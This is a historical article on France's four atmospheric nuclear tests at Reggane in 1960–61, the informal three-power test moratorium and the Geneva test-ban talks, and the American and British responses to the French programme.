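# French nuclear tests in the Sahara, 1960–61, and the collapse of the nuclear testing moratorium

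## The three-power halt in nuclear testing, 1958 to 1961

Between February 1960 and April 1961, France exploded four nuclear devices in the open air near Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara. The only countries that had tested nuclear weapons before then, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, had begun an informal moratorium on testing in November 1958, which France never joined. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961 with a new series of tests, and gave the French explosions as one of its reasons. How much they influenced the Soviet decision is an open question, and part of the answer lies in how loosely the three powers had arranged their halt.

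### What a nuclear test is for

A state with the right materials and skills can build a nuclear device in a laboratory, but it cannot rely on the device without test explosions. The simplest nuclear weapons get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Testing one shows whether the ignition mechanism works and how large the yield is, according to *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a guide for diplomats (Schmalberger, 1991). Weapons designers state yield, the energy of the explosion, as an equivalent weight of TNT. A kiloton is equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton to a million tons, or about 4.18 × 10¹⁵ joules.

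Hydrogen bombs take far more testing than fission bombs. They depend on fusion, the merging of light nuclei, which starts only at roughly 100 million degrees. Only a fission explosion can produce that heat, so every hydrogen bomb contains a fission bomb as a trigger. Designers need several tests to get a trigger that ignites the fusion fuel reliably, and many more to make it smaller and lighter. The trigger is the heaviest part of the weapon, so its weight affects what a missile can carry and how far.

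The three powers had already tested extensively when they stopped. An official American count reproduced in Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966) lists 174 announced American explosions, 53 Soviet and 21 British up to the end of October 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union had also carried out tests without announcing them. France had not yet tested a bomb. A halt at that date left three states with hydrogen bombs and would have stopped France before it had shown that it could make any nuclear bomb.

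Where a state tests also matters, because an atmospheric test, in the open air, throws up radioactive debris that returns as fallout, some of it within a day and some of it years later and far away. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini, in the Pacific, yielded 15 megatons, more than its makers had expected. The fallout reached 28 Americans, 236 Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died. The three powers still kept testing in the atmosphere, and *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 such tests between 1953 and 1958. Fear of fallout did more than any theory of arms control to make testing a public issue.

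An underground test keeps most of the debris below the surface and is much harder for anyone else to detect. An explosion in the air can be detected from its sound waves and drifting radioactive particles, but the tremor from one deep in rock can look like an earthquake. Western governments therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil before they would give up underground tests for good, and most of the arguing between 1958 and 1961 was about those inspectors. The four French explosions, the Gerboise tests, were all atmospheric and could be detected without inspectors.

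### Three governments stop, each on its own terms

The moratorium had no text and no signatories. It grew out of national declarations that did not match.

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it was suspending testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both were about to begin their own series and declined, but they agreed to a meeting of scientists, the Conference of Experts, held in Geneva that July and August. The conference concluded that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions of one kiloton or more and nine in ten underground explosions of five kilotons or more.

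The day after the scientists finished, the American president, Dwight Eisenhower, proposed negotiations from 31 October. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), he offered to suspend American tests for one year from that date unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States would then renew the suspension year by year, provided that an inspection system was working and other disarmament measures were progressing. Britain issued a similar statement. The one-year limit was a compromise inside Washington. According to Jacobson and Stein, the State Department wanted to stop testing when the talks began, while the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, wanted to keep testing until a treaty was in force.

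Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to the talks but rejected the terms. He wanted an immediate permanent ban and called a one-year pause "completely meaningless", since preparing the next test series took about a year anyway. He also argued that Western testing since March had released him from his own suspension. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September and had conducted fourteen tests by 25 October, half of them in the megaton range. The Americans were hurrying too, in an effort nicknamed Operation Deadline, and fired their last shot shortly before midnight on 30 October.

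The talks opened on 31 October with two of the three powers observing a halt. The Soviet Union exploded another device on 1 November and one more on 3 November. Its foreign ministry had said the country would keep testing until it had matched the number of Western tests since March. The Atomic Energy Commission announced both explosions on 7 November and described them as fairly small. Eisenhower responded the same day in a *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). He said that the Soviet tests had freed the United States from its offer, but that it would continue its suspension "for the time being", and that he understood Britain would do the same.

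The Soviet Union then stopped testing as well, without announcing it. At the end of November its delegate in Geneva was still defending its right to test, but Jacobson and Stein found no public evidence of any Soviet explosion between 3 November 1958 and September 1961. The moratorium thus began with no common starting date, and the Soviet Union insisted that it was under no obligation to observe it.

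The halt also had no inspections, and each government monitored the others with its own instruments. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1958) quotes the offer by Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, of a year's suspension "without controls".

The commitments weakened over time. In August 1959 the United States extended its suspension to the end of the year, Britain undertook not to test while the talks remained useful, and the Soviet Union pledged not to be the first to resume. Four months later Eisenhower let the American commitment lapse. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) declared the United States free to test from 1 January 1960 and promised only to announce any resumption beforehand. Accounts differ on whether a moratorium still existed after that. The National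 Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a chapter in an American study of arms control, treats it as formally over by 1961, whereas Jacobson and Stein write of the Soviet Union breaking it. The second usage fits what the three governments did, since none of them tested, but for its last twenty months the halt consisted of little more than each government waiting for another to test first.

### The Geneva test-ban conference

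The negotiation that ran alongside the halt gave it its purpose. At the Geneva test-ban conference, James Wadsworth led the American delegation, David Ormsby-Gore the British and Semen Tsarapkin the Soviet. The delegations met in private and needed three hours off the record to agree on a title. They settled on "discontinuance" of tests because the Americans could read it as a suspension and the Soviet side as a permanent end. They then spent three weeks trying to agree on an agenda before abandoning the attempt.

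By December 1960 the delegations had adopted a preamble, seventeen articles and two annexes of a draft treaty. They had the most difficulty agreeing on inspection. The Western delegations wanted an international staff under a commission that decided most questions by majority vote. The Soviet delegation regarded inspection as a cover for spying, and wanted mostly local crews at the control posts and a veto over any inspection.

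New American data made this worse. The Conference of Experts had estimated that its network would be unable to distinguish between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year from underground explosions of five kilotons or more. In early 1959 American scientists raised the figure to about 1,500, which also increased the number of inspections the West might request. Burr and Montford consider the revision mistaken, but it still damaged the talks.

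The two sides came closest to agreement in the spring of 1960. They had agreed in principle on a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, which would be paused temporarily. Their main remaining disagreements were over the length of the pause and the number of inspections each year. Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were to discuss both at a summit in Paris that May, but on 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. When the conference reconvened in March 1961, under a new American president, John F. Kennedy, the Soviet delegation withdrew its earlier consent to a single neutral administrator for the control system. It demanded three administrators instead, one from each bloc and one from the neutral states, who could act only if they all agreed. The Americans lowered the number of inspections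 they wanted in the Soviet Union to between 12 and 20 a year, while the Soviet Union offered three.

### No rule for a fourth country

France belonged to NATO, the military alliance that joined the United States, Britain and much of Western Europe against the Soviet Union, and it had sent scientists to the Conference of Experts, but it took no part in the test-ban conference. Eisenhower had addressed his offer to "other nations which have tested nuclear weapons", and France was still preparing its first test. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in December 1958 that France had refused to join. The refusal cannot have surprised American officials, because the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, had told Eisenhower again the day before the August offer that his government was opposed. Jacobson and Stein conclude that the Americans heavily discounted the French view, or perhaps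 ignored it.

According to the same magazine article, some State Department officials who favoured a ban thought a few French tests would make little difference to the Soviet Union, because France could not afford a large stockpile.

Diplomats called the general difficulty the "nth country problem", and they had chances to deal with it. At the United Nations that autumn, India proposed that all other states refrain from testing while the three powers negotiated. The General Assembly rejected the proposal and adopted a Western resolution, by 49 votes to 9 with 22 abstentions, that urged only the parties to the Geneva talks not to test while they were negotiating. France abstained, although the resolution did not apply to it.

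The Soviet draft treaty at Geneva contained an article that would have committed the three governments to promote a no-testing pledge by every other state. The Western delegations rejected it because they did not want to take responsibility for what other sovereign states did, and they knew France's position. The article that the three delegations adopted bound each party to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" nuclear tests anywhere. That wording would have barred Britain and the United States from helping France to test, but would not have required them to stop French tests.

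Early in the talks, Ormsby-Gore asked the Soviet delegation whether the treaty would lapse if the three powers signed it and did their best to dissuade others from testing, but another state tested anyway. Tsarapkin's reply was vague and left the question unanswered. The moratorium provided even less guidance than the unfinished treaty, since it consisted only of each government's promises about its own tests. If France exploded a bomb, each participant could decide for itself how to respond.

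### Timeline, October 1958 to September 1961

Two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, the Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, gave his parliament a chronology of the talks in *Nuclear Test* (1961). He firmly supported the West, but his dates agree with Jacobson and Stein's where the two accounts overlap. Most of the dates in this section come from one account or the other.

- **31 October 1958:** The Geneva test-ban conference opens, and the American and British suspensions begin.
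- **1 and 3 November 1958:** The Soviet Union explodes two devices, its last known tests for almost three years.
- **August 1959:** The three governments renew their undertakings in separate statements.
- **31 December 1959:** The American commitment expires, though the United States does not resume testing.
- **13 February 1960:** France explodes its first device, Gerboise Bleue.
- **1 April 1960:** France explodes its second, Gerboise Blanche.
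- **1 May 1960:** Soviet forces shoot down the U-2.
- **27 December 1960:** France explodes its third device, Gerboise Rouge.
- **21 March 1961:** The Geneva conference resumes after a recess of more than three months.
- **25 April 1961:** France explodes its fourth device, Gerboise Verte.
- **15 May 1961:** The Soviet Union states at Geneva that further tests by France or other NATO members might oblige it to resume testing (the 15 May warning).
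- **13 August 1961:** The building of the Berlin Wall begins.
- **30 August 1961:** The Soviet Union announces that it will resume testing.
- **1 September 1961:** The Soviet Union explodes the first device of its new series, in the atmosphere.
- **3 September 1961:** Kennedy and Macmillan propose an immediate ban on atmospheric tests, without inspection.
- **5 September 1961:** Kennedy orders American underground tests to resume.
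- **9 September 1961:** The Geneva conference adjourns.

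## Why France refused to stop, and the four tests it carried out

When the three powers stopped testing, France was fifteen months away from its first explosion. It had a site under construction in the desert and a target date, but no proof that its bomb would work. France had more to lose from a halt than the United States because it still had more to learn from testing. Stopping would mean giving up the bomb itself, while the United States would lose only refinements to weapons it already had.

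By stopping, France would have lost much more than one explosion. Burrows, Norris and colleagues, in a working paper on French testing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, quote a director of the French test centres as saying in 1985 that each type of French warhead had needed around 20 tests. They estimate that modern American warheads needed six to eight. The comparison is rough, because the American designers of the 1980s had better computers and far more data from earlier tests, but it suggests how much a country that started late had to gain from continuing.

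### A test date fixed before the halt

Charles de Gaulle founded the French atomic energy commission, the CEA, in October 1945, while he headed the provisional government. Accounts differ on when France decided to build a bomb. Burrows and colleagues date the official decision to 1954. Bataille and Revol (2002), in *Les incidences environnementales et sanitaires des essais nucléaires effectués par la France*, a parliamentary report on the effects of the tests, give February 1956. Cabinets rarely lasted a year under the Fourth Republic, which governed France until 1958, and the policy took shape in small steps under several of them.

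Both dates for the original decision fall before British and French troops landed in Egypt in the autumn of 1956, so the Suez crisis can only have hardened an existing policy, although many accounts give it as the turning point. Britain and France were trying to take back the Suez Canal, which the Egyptian government had nationalised, and American pressure forced them to withdraw. South African History Online's *25 April 1961* is typical in arguing that France then lost faith in its allies' willingness to defend French interests and came to see a bomb of its own as vital. The work did speed up around then. The CEA's history of its weapons branch (2025) records a second agreement with the armed forces in 1956 and new weapons centres at Moronvilliers and Valduc in 1957.

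French engineers had to work out most of the design for themselves. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *French Nuclear Program* (2017), the United States strictly enforced nuclear secrecy and France developed its programme independently. The Americans did let French delegations visit the Nevada test site in 1957 and 1958, where they learned about the effects of a nuclear explosion but not how to produce one. The visitors included General Charles Ailleret, often called the father of the French bomb. At an atmospheric test called Smoky, on 31 August 1957, the French tried out two underground personnel shelters, three shelter entrances and some of their instruments. They put mice in the shelters to see whether occupants would survive. According to Burrows and colleagues, the Americans planned to give the French only unclassified results.

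France chose to test in the Sahara after ruling out several islands. The Kerguelen Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean, were too far away and too stormy, and neither Clipperton Island nor the Tuamotu Archipelago, both in the Pacific, had an airfield. In the Sahara, the prevailing winds would carry the radioactive cloud east over empty desert. The government chose the area around Reggane in July 1957 and set aside 108,000 square kilometres, about the size of Bulgaria. Up to 10,000 soldiers and civilians came to work there.

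On 11 April 1958, eleven days after the Soviet Union announced its own suspension of testing, the prime minister, Félix Gaillard, ordered preparations for a test in the first quarter of 1960. His government fell within days, and the Fourth Republic collapsed the following month, when an army revolt in Algiers over the war against Algerian independence brought de Gaulle back to power. De Gaulle confirmed the order on 22 July, exactly a month before Eisenhower offered a one-year suspension. France therefore had a site, a deadline and a new leader committed to both before there was any three-power halt to join.

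*A "Nuclear Coup"?* (Tertrais, 2013), a study of the last Gerboise test, describes two aims of de Gaulle's that soon became connected: to turn a nominal nuclear capability into an operational force, and to settle the Algerian question so that France could pursue an ambitious foreign policy. On 3 November 1959 he gave the armed forces a speech that outlined a new defence policy and pointed towards leaving NATO's integrated command, but did not mention Algeria. Few officers shared these priorities. About 480,000 French troops were fighting in Algeria, and most of the army had little interest in an independent deterrent. The prime minister, Michel Debré, also had to overcome resistance from the left, the right and the centre to get the money for the bomb through parliament in 1960.

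France's refusal therefore came more from a determined president and a capable atomic agency than from a united country. This did not make the policy easier for outsiders to change, because those who doubted the bomb did not control the programme.

### The French case against a test halt

French officials stated their position publicly on 29 August 1959, the day after the Soviet Union pledged not to be the first of the three to resume testing. The Press' *French Bomb* (1959) reported from Paris that, according to these officials, the Soviet decision did not bind France, and France considered itself entirely free to prepare its plutonium bomb until the Geneva test-ban conference produced an agreement.

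This limited argument rested on the fact that France had made no promise to stop testing. It left open what France would do if the conference succeeded, and a hopeful reader might have concluded that France would join a signed treaty.

At the United Nations that autumn, the French delegate, Jules Moch, a former minister with long experience of arms negotiations, presented French testing as part of the wider issue of disarmament. On 22 October he put forward French proposals in the General Assembly's main political committee (reproduced in a UN document, Moch, 1959, *General and complete disarmament*). When African and Asian states tried to stop the Sahara test, the French delegation compared it with the many tests the three powers had already carried out. Sudan's delegate rejected the comparison because of where the three powers had exploded their devices (UN, *First Committee, 1047th Meeting*,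 1959). Moch also defended the Sahara on practical grounds, calling the site deserted and "much closer than the atolls at the antipodes of France" in a clip that French television news broadcast on the day of the first test (INA, *Defense of French nuclear tests*, 1960).

Italy supported the principle behind the French case. The UN's *First Committee, 1049th Meeting* (1959) records its delegate's argument that France's right to become a nuclear power belonged in a discussion of general disarmament, which "must exclude discrimination against or in favour of individual countries". A test halt on its own failed that standard because, although the same rule applied to everyone, only France, which was about to build a bomb, would have had to stop before it had one.

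France's foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, set out the full condition in a telegram to his ambassador in Washington on 6 July 1961 (*Télégramme de Maurice Couve de Murville à Hervé Alphand*). France could not consider ending nuclear tests or the manufacture of nuclear weapons, he wrote, without "decisive measures" to convert existing stocks to peaceful purposes. The conversion had to be substantial from the beginning and in proportion to those stocks.

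France's demand that the three powers disarm as well as stop testing is hard to fault on its own terms. A government that stops testing keeps its weapons and what it has learned from earlier tests. The three powers could go on making bombs to proven designs, since neither the moratorium nor the Geneva draft limited production. A test halt would therefore have removed no warheads, and its main lasting effect would have been to keep other countries from developing nuclear weapons. The three powers could call that a useful result, as did many people who feared the spread of nuclear weapons. But they were asking France to accept permanent inferiority to its own allies as well as to the Soviet Union, and they offered nothing in exchange. If they began to dismantle their stocks at the same time, they would share the sacrifice and France would have a reason to join.

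As an alternative, Couve de Murville proposed beginning disarmament with the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, because inspection could still be very effective there. A first phase of perhaps five or six years would ban weapons of mass destruction in orbit, require notice of rocket launches, and limit the numbers of missiles, aircraft, surface ships and submarines. Inspectors would watch air bases, launch sites, naval bases and factories. The day before, he had told the ambassador that it would be hard to agree with the Americans on atomic weapons because they always put ending tests first.

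The telegram is useful evidence because Couve de Murville was writing privately to his own ambassador. He described the demand on stocks as a position that "remains the same", so it was more than public rhetoric. He also warned that the paper committed only his officials and that the cabinet had not discussed it.

The same telegram gives reasons to doubt that France expected anyone to meet its terms. Couve de Murville thought his plan's second phase, which contained the more radical measures, was desirable but unlikely to happen. He opposed an American idea for a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first because he thought it would seriously affect Western strategy. France was asking the nuclear powers to start giving up their stocks while it relied on an alliance strategy that needed them. After nearly three years, the Geneva conference had not even agreed on how many times a year inspectors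 could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Checking that three governments had declared and converted their bombs would have required far more access.

The timetable also suggests that the disarmament argument did not cause the policy. Gaillard and de Gaulle fixed the date of the test without waiting to see whether the three powers would disarm. France had ordered the test before the Geneva conference opened, but on the day of the first explosion the government announced that "the failure of disarmament talks" had led it to arm its forces with atomic weapons, and that disarmament remained its final aim. *Sahara A-Test In Spite Of U.N. Vote*, a newspaper article from November 1959, reported that nobody expected France to give up its plans, however the General Assembly voted.

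France went on using a version of the argument long after it had built its own arsenal. Burrows and colleagues quote Jacques Chirac, then prime minister, telling Soviet television in 1987 that France would stop testing once the United States and the Soviet Union had as few warheads as it did. France had almost 500 by then. It had earlier asked for nuclear stocks to be converted and now asked for them to be equal, but the condition still depended on steps that other countries were not about to take.

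The French complaint about unfairness could still be valid, and it may have been sincere as well as convenient. The three powers never offered real cuts, so France could keep saying that it would stop testing under the right conditions without having to prove it.

### Why Britain could stop

Britain also had a smaller arsenal than the two largest powers and a strong wish for independence, yet it accepted the halt. It already had a working hydrogen bomb, and it could learn from the United States much of what it would otherwise have had to learn by testing. On 3 July 1958, seven weeks before Eisenhower's offer, the two countries had signed an agreement to exchange information on the design of nuclear weapons.

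The American law that allowed the exchange limited it to allies that had made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons. Britain qualified, but France, which had never exploded a nuclear device, did not. The obvious way for France to show substantial progress was to test one. The American government, which wanted testing to stop, had therefore made a record of testing a condition for sharing its secrets.

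### The four explosions at Reggane

All four Gerboise devices used plutonium. France had no large supply of highly enriched uranium, the other common bomb material, until its plant at Pierrelatte started up in 1967. In a plutonium bomb, chemical explosives surrounding the plutonium core squeeze it inwards, a process called implosion. A source inside or beside the core then releases a burst of neutrons, which split the plutonium atoms and start the chain reaction. If the burst comes before the explosives have fully compressed the core, the bomb blows itself apart and wastes most of its plutonium.

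The main base for the tests was 15 kilometres from the town of Reggane, the command post at Hamoudia was 35 kilometres beyond the base, and the firing area was another 15 kilometres out. A joint military and civilian unit carried out the tests. Political approval came from Paris, and the authorities at Reggane then chose the exact day based on the weather.

| Test | Date | Position of device | Intended yield | Actual yield | Whose figures |
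|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerboise Bleue | 13 February 1960 | 105-metre tower | 60–70 kilotons | 60–70 kilotons, or the top of that range | Burrows and colleagues for the range; Bataille and Revol for the top of it |
| Gerboise Blanche | 1 April 1960 | Platform at ground level | Deliberately low | Under 5 kilotons | French official figure |
| Gerboise Rouge | 27 December 1960 | Tower | Higher than the result | Under 5 kilotons | Bataille and Revol |
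| Gerboise Verte | 25 April 1961 | Tower | 6–18 kilotons, or 15 | 0.7–1.2 kilotons, or 0.7 | A CEA report and the engineer Pierre Billaud, both in Tertrais |

Gerboise Bleue worked as its makers intended, and de Gaulle's message that morning began "Hurrah for France!" The bomb's yield was about three times that of the first American or British test, which suggests that the French designed it with a usable weapon in mind, as well as a demonstration.

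The army used the explosion to find out what its equipment could withstand. It placed tanks, aircraft, shelters, helmets and parts of warships at different distances from the tower. It included the warship parts to learn whether a nuclear blast could capsize a ship. Medical staff tested radiation meters and exposed guinea pigs, fish and birds to the explosion. A pilotless aircraft flew into the cloud to measure its radioactivity.

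Fallout from this test reached Nigeria, as Chloë Mayoux has described in a study of the British response. Bataille and Revol, who rely on French official measurements, maintain that the amounts were small. At most of the French monitoring stations, the highest radioactivity in rain in 1960 was about a tenth of the level in 1959, which came from the other powers' earlier tests. Those figures support France's complaint that the loudest critics of its fallout included countries that had produced far more, but they do not resolve the objection of people who had agreed to neither France's tests nor the earlier ones.

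**Gerboise Blanche** followed only seven weeks later because the French had already built the device as a spare, in case the first failed or performed badly. They fired it on a platform at ground level. An explosion there digs a crater and throws up heavy contaminated debris, so they moved the firing point about 15 kilometres south to keep the debris away from the ground they needed for later tests. Bataille and Revol report that the contamination was much less than the planners had feared.

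The armed forces ministry gave the device's weight as 2,840 pounds (nearly 1.3 tonnes) and described the test as a new stage in making warheads smaller. For its deterrent, France needed a bomb that an aircraft could carry, so weight mattered as much as yield at this point. Burrows and colleagues write in their main text that France fired all four devices from towers, but their table places this one on a platform, as Bataille and Revol do.

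**Gerboise Rouge**, nearly nine months later, fell short of its target yield. Bataille and Revol report that this raised doubts about the test's validity, and that French researchers returned to the question repeatedly. French officials described the test as essentially a physics experiment, intended to study what happens inside a nuclear explosion and how to protect people from the radiation. The army again set out aircraft and radars, this time with mice and goats, and had troops practise fighting in nuclear conditions.

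The shortfall gave France a further reason to continue testing, because it showed that French engineers could not yet predict how changes to their design would affect the explosion. An earlier test had shown that the basic design worked, but they had no other country's data to consult when changing it.

**Gerboise Verte** was meant to test a new arrangement of the explosives and core that would make the bomb safer to handle. Tertrais has reconstructed the days before the test from memoirs, interviews and information from the CEA. The order of 30 March 1961 allowed a test on or after 24 April, but the engineers needed more time to prepare the device, and the date moved to 1 May.

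On the night of 21 April, four retired or displaced generals led by Maurice Challe seized Algiers to prevent de Gaulle from granting Algeria independence. They soon had the support of about 25,000 troops. De Gaulle learned of the revolt early on 22 April and by late that morning had decided to bring the test forward. According to the physicist Yves Rocard, one of the leaders of the French programme, Challe telephoned the commander of the test unit, General Jean Thiry, whom he knew well from the air force, and urged him to keep the "little bomb" for the rebels.

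Thiry hesitated for about a day. The commander of French forces in the Sahara had sided with the revolt, and some of the soldiers at Reggane openly sympathised with it. News bulletins on the base carried statements from both Algiers and Paris. The forecast winds for 24 April were unfavourable, which gave Thiry a good reason to wait, or a good excuse. But the desert was getting hotter every day, and the technical staff were pressing him to fire before the heat made the instruments too unreliable or the rebels took the device.

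He settled on dawn on 25 April. The engineers sent a heavily guarded but empty official convoy towards the tower, while one of them drove the bomb's core there in his Citroën 2CV. At three in the morning the base cut its communications with Algiers so that Paris could announce the test first. Sand was blowing across the site, and Billaud believed that under normal conditions Thiry should have postponed the test. Thiry went ahead at 6:05. No one at Reggane knew that the four generals had given up in Algiers about four hours earlier.

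The explosion released perhaps a twentieth of the energy its designers had planned. Billaud, the engineer in charge of the device, thought the heat and sand had made the neutron burst come five millionths of a second too soon. The analyst Jean-Damien Pô, whom Tertrais also cites, writes that the team had not finished preparing the neutron source when the order came from Paris. Both explanations suggest that the test was rushed. The bad weather also spoiled the measurements, which may be why the CEA's classified report gives several values for the yield.

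Burrows and colleagues accept the traditional explanation that France fired the device early to keep it out of rebel hands. Tertrais finds that this was a worry at the base but probably not in Paris. Three people close to de Gaulle, including his defence minister, Pierre Messmer, later said that de Gaulle wanted to show the rebels and the rest of the world who was in charge. Tertrais argues that if de Gaulle had feared a capture, he would have had the device destroyed or fired at once. Instead, the military exercise planned for the test went ahead as usual and the scientists waited for dawn. The rebels would also have struggled to use the device, which was experimental, needed an automatic assembly system in the tower, and was not designed to be moved and set off elsewhere. Tertrais has the better evidence, though fear of capture clearly influenced Thiry's choice of day.

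Either way, the date of the test resulted from a crisis within the French army. The Geneva test-ban conference had resumed five weeks earlier, and Tertrais's account gives no sign that anyone in Paris considered how the test would affect it. The Soviet delegation issued the 15 May warning twenty days after the explosion. Officials in Moscow could have read the timing as a deliberate insult to the talks or as a signal from NATO, although de Gaulle had been thinking about Algiers.

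The Gerboise tests gave France one full technical success, then a low-yield shot of a spare device, then two disappointments. The first French operational bomb, the AN 11, drew on all four devices, but engineers did not successfully test its prototype until May 1962. The air force had it in service on Mirage IV bombers in 1964. If the government had stopped testing after Gerboise Verte, it would have suffered all the diplomatic damage of becoming a nuclear power without yet having a weapon it could rely on.

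### The move underground

French planners began looking for an alternative to atmospheric testing before they fired their first bomb. In late December 1959 the CEA's weapons branch prepared a secret mission to find an underground site in Corsica, and in January 1960 its team drove around the island and chose an abandoned silver mine. They estimated the effects of an explosion there from American data on underground shots in Nevada. When Corsicans learned of the plan that spring, politicians of all parties opposed it, crowds filled the streets and the town of Ajaccio held a general strike. The government had dropped the idea by June.

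The Corsicans succeeded where foreign governments had failed, but France only moved the tests to a granite mountain near In Ekker, in southern Algeria, 150 kilometres north of Tamanrasset. The decision to move underground came before the last Gerboise shot, since Tertrais notes that the French already planned Verte as their final atmospheric test in the Sahara. Bataille and Revol explain the move partly as a response to criticism of fallout, which had not persuaded France to stop testing.

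At In Ekker, crews dug horizontal tunnels, about a kilometre long in total, into the mountain. Each ended in a spiral, so that the shock of the explosion would crush the passage shut before molten rock and gas could escape. A concrete plug closed the entrance. The method resembled the one the Americans used in Nevada, but in the second test, Béryl, on 1 May 1962, the tunnel closed too late and between 5 and 10 per cent of the radioactivity escaped. The cloud passed over the command post, where two government ministers were watching.

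The first underground test, Agathe, took place on 7 November 1961, with a yield of less than 20 kilotons. Bataille and Revol give that date in their list of tests, but elsewhere they write that the series started on 3 November. Some reference works wrongly class Agathe as atmospheric, which would make it France's fifth atmospheric test. On either date, it came more than two months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, so it cannot have contributed to the end of the moratorium. Only the four Gerboise tests took place while the three powers were observing the moratorium.

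French leaders had doubts about the Sahara from early on. One speaker told an Assemblée nationale hearing on French testing in the Pacific that historians disagree about when the government chose to leave the Sahara. Jean-Marc Regnault traces the choice to a defence committee meeting on 12 November 1958, less than two weeks after the Geneva conference opened. Testing in the Sahara already seemed to have no future at that meeting, and the scientist Francis Perrin raised the possibility of Polynesia. Other historians date the decision later. If Regnault is right, France was planning for a second test site before it had used its first.

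France kept testing in Algeria after the country became independent in July 1962. The Evian Accords of that March let France use its test sites until 1967, according to Jadaliyya, an online magazine on the Middle East, and eleven of the thirteen underground explosions came after independence. The French Senate counts 210 French nuclear tests between 1960 and 1996, the first seventeen of them in the Sahara. France did not sign the 1963 treaty against atmospheric testing, and in 1966 it resumed atmospheric tests over the atolls of Polynesia.

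## How the United States and Britain handled their ally's tests

While France prepared its first test, the United States and Britain were trying to persuade the Soviet Union to stop testing permanently. A French explosion was likely to make that harder, but Britain ruled out asking France to abandon its tests, and American officials spent more time discussing how far to help the French programme than how to stop it.

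Both allies took a sympathetic line mainly because they wanted other things from de Gaulle, according to *Explosive Challenge* (O'Driscoll, 2009), a study of the diplomacy before the first test. Macmillan hoped to take Britain into the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, and needed French support to do so. He also wanted French backing for a four-power summit that might ease tension with Moscow. The Americans did not want to alienate a key NATO member. Both governments took this line even though the State Department worried about Soviet propaganda in Africa and Asia and Macmillan faced a noisy anti-nuclear movement at home.

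### Nuclear aid and the American secrecy law

On 18 August 1959, Eisenhower complained to the National Security Council that de Gaulle was trying to force concessions from the United States, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 417th Meeting of the National Security Council*. De Gaulle had refused to accept American nuclear weapons unless France controlled them, and had taken French naval forces out of NATO control. Eisenhower said he would not be "blackmailed", but he thought it "silly as could be" to deny modern weapons to NATO allies. He compared it to fighting with bows and arrows, acquiring pistols, and then refusing to give pistols to friends although the enemy already had them.

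Douglas Dillon of the State Department saw no chance that Congress would pass a law allowing direct nuclear aid to France. He and most of his colleagues preferred to offer France a place in some shared European nuclear authority, which Congress might accept. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, doubted that such a scheme would discourage the French from building their own bomb and wanted an early decision on whether to help France directly.

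When the council returned to the subject around the end of October, Gordon Gray, the president's national security adviser, proposed studying direct aid "if and when France successfully explodes a nuclear device". The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 422d Meeting of the National Security Council* shows that the secretary of state, Christian Herter, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, corrected him, saying that Congress had meant to exclude France until it could do more than set off a single bomb. Herter said that the French understood this. Gray accepted the point and said that the United States would not help countries join the nuclear club but might help those already in it.

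In the published parts of the two discussions, nobody remarked that this rule encouraged France to test or mentioned the Geneva test-ban conference, though several paragraphs remain secret. Warren Burgess, the ambassador to NATO, came closest to proposing a policy of restraint when he suggested that withholding aid would delay a French nuclear capability and give the allies time to devise controls. Eisenhower thought it "as sure as day follows night" that a number of countries would have nuclear weapons within ten years, a belief that would have given him little reason to quarrel with an ally just to delay one of them.

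On 11 April 1960, ten days after Gerboise Blanche, McCone met the leaders of the CEA in Paris. According to the State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* (1960), the CEA's Pierre Couture asked whether two explosions now made France eligible for American design information, and whether the United States would help France organise underground tests. McCone refused both requests. He said that the law still barred help with weapons design, and that any help with testing would be inconsistent with the American position at Geneva and "would bring our sincerity into question". He added that France could find all the essential information about underground testing in published American reports.

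Francis Perrin of the CEA then suggested that with American help on underground tests, France might be able to join a three-power agreement to stop testing much sooner. After his colleague Bertrand Goldschmidt intervened, Perrin said this was only his personal opinion and that the French government had taken no position.

This is the clearest hint of a bargain in the American records from these months, but McCone had good reason not to pursue it. The United States would have had to help a country outside the Geneva talks test in order to persuade it to stop, while telling the Soviet delegation at those talks that it wanted all testing to end. Perrin also probably could not have delivered his side of the bargain. When Couve de Murville set out France's conditions fifteen months later, he asked for the conversion of existing nuclear stocks and did not mention technical help.

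France wanted other things from the United States. In May 1959 the Americans agreed to sell France enriched uranium for a land-based prototype submarine reactor, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. At the April 1960 meeting McCone saw no insuperable obstacle to supplying highly enriched uranium for a French research reactor. His commission had also just told the French that it would not object if American firms sold them unclassified parts for the uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte. On 8 April, a week after the second test, the commission cleared the State Department to negotiate an agreement on training French NATO forces to use nuclear weapons, according to another State Department note. The two governments concluded that agreement in 1961. None of these records shows an American official making a sale or an agreement conditional on an end to French testing.

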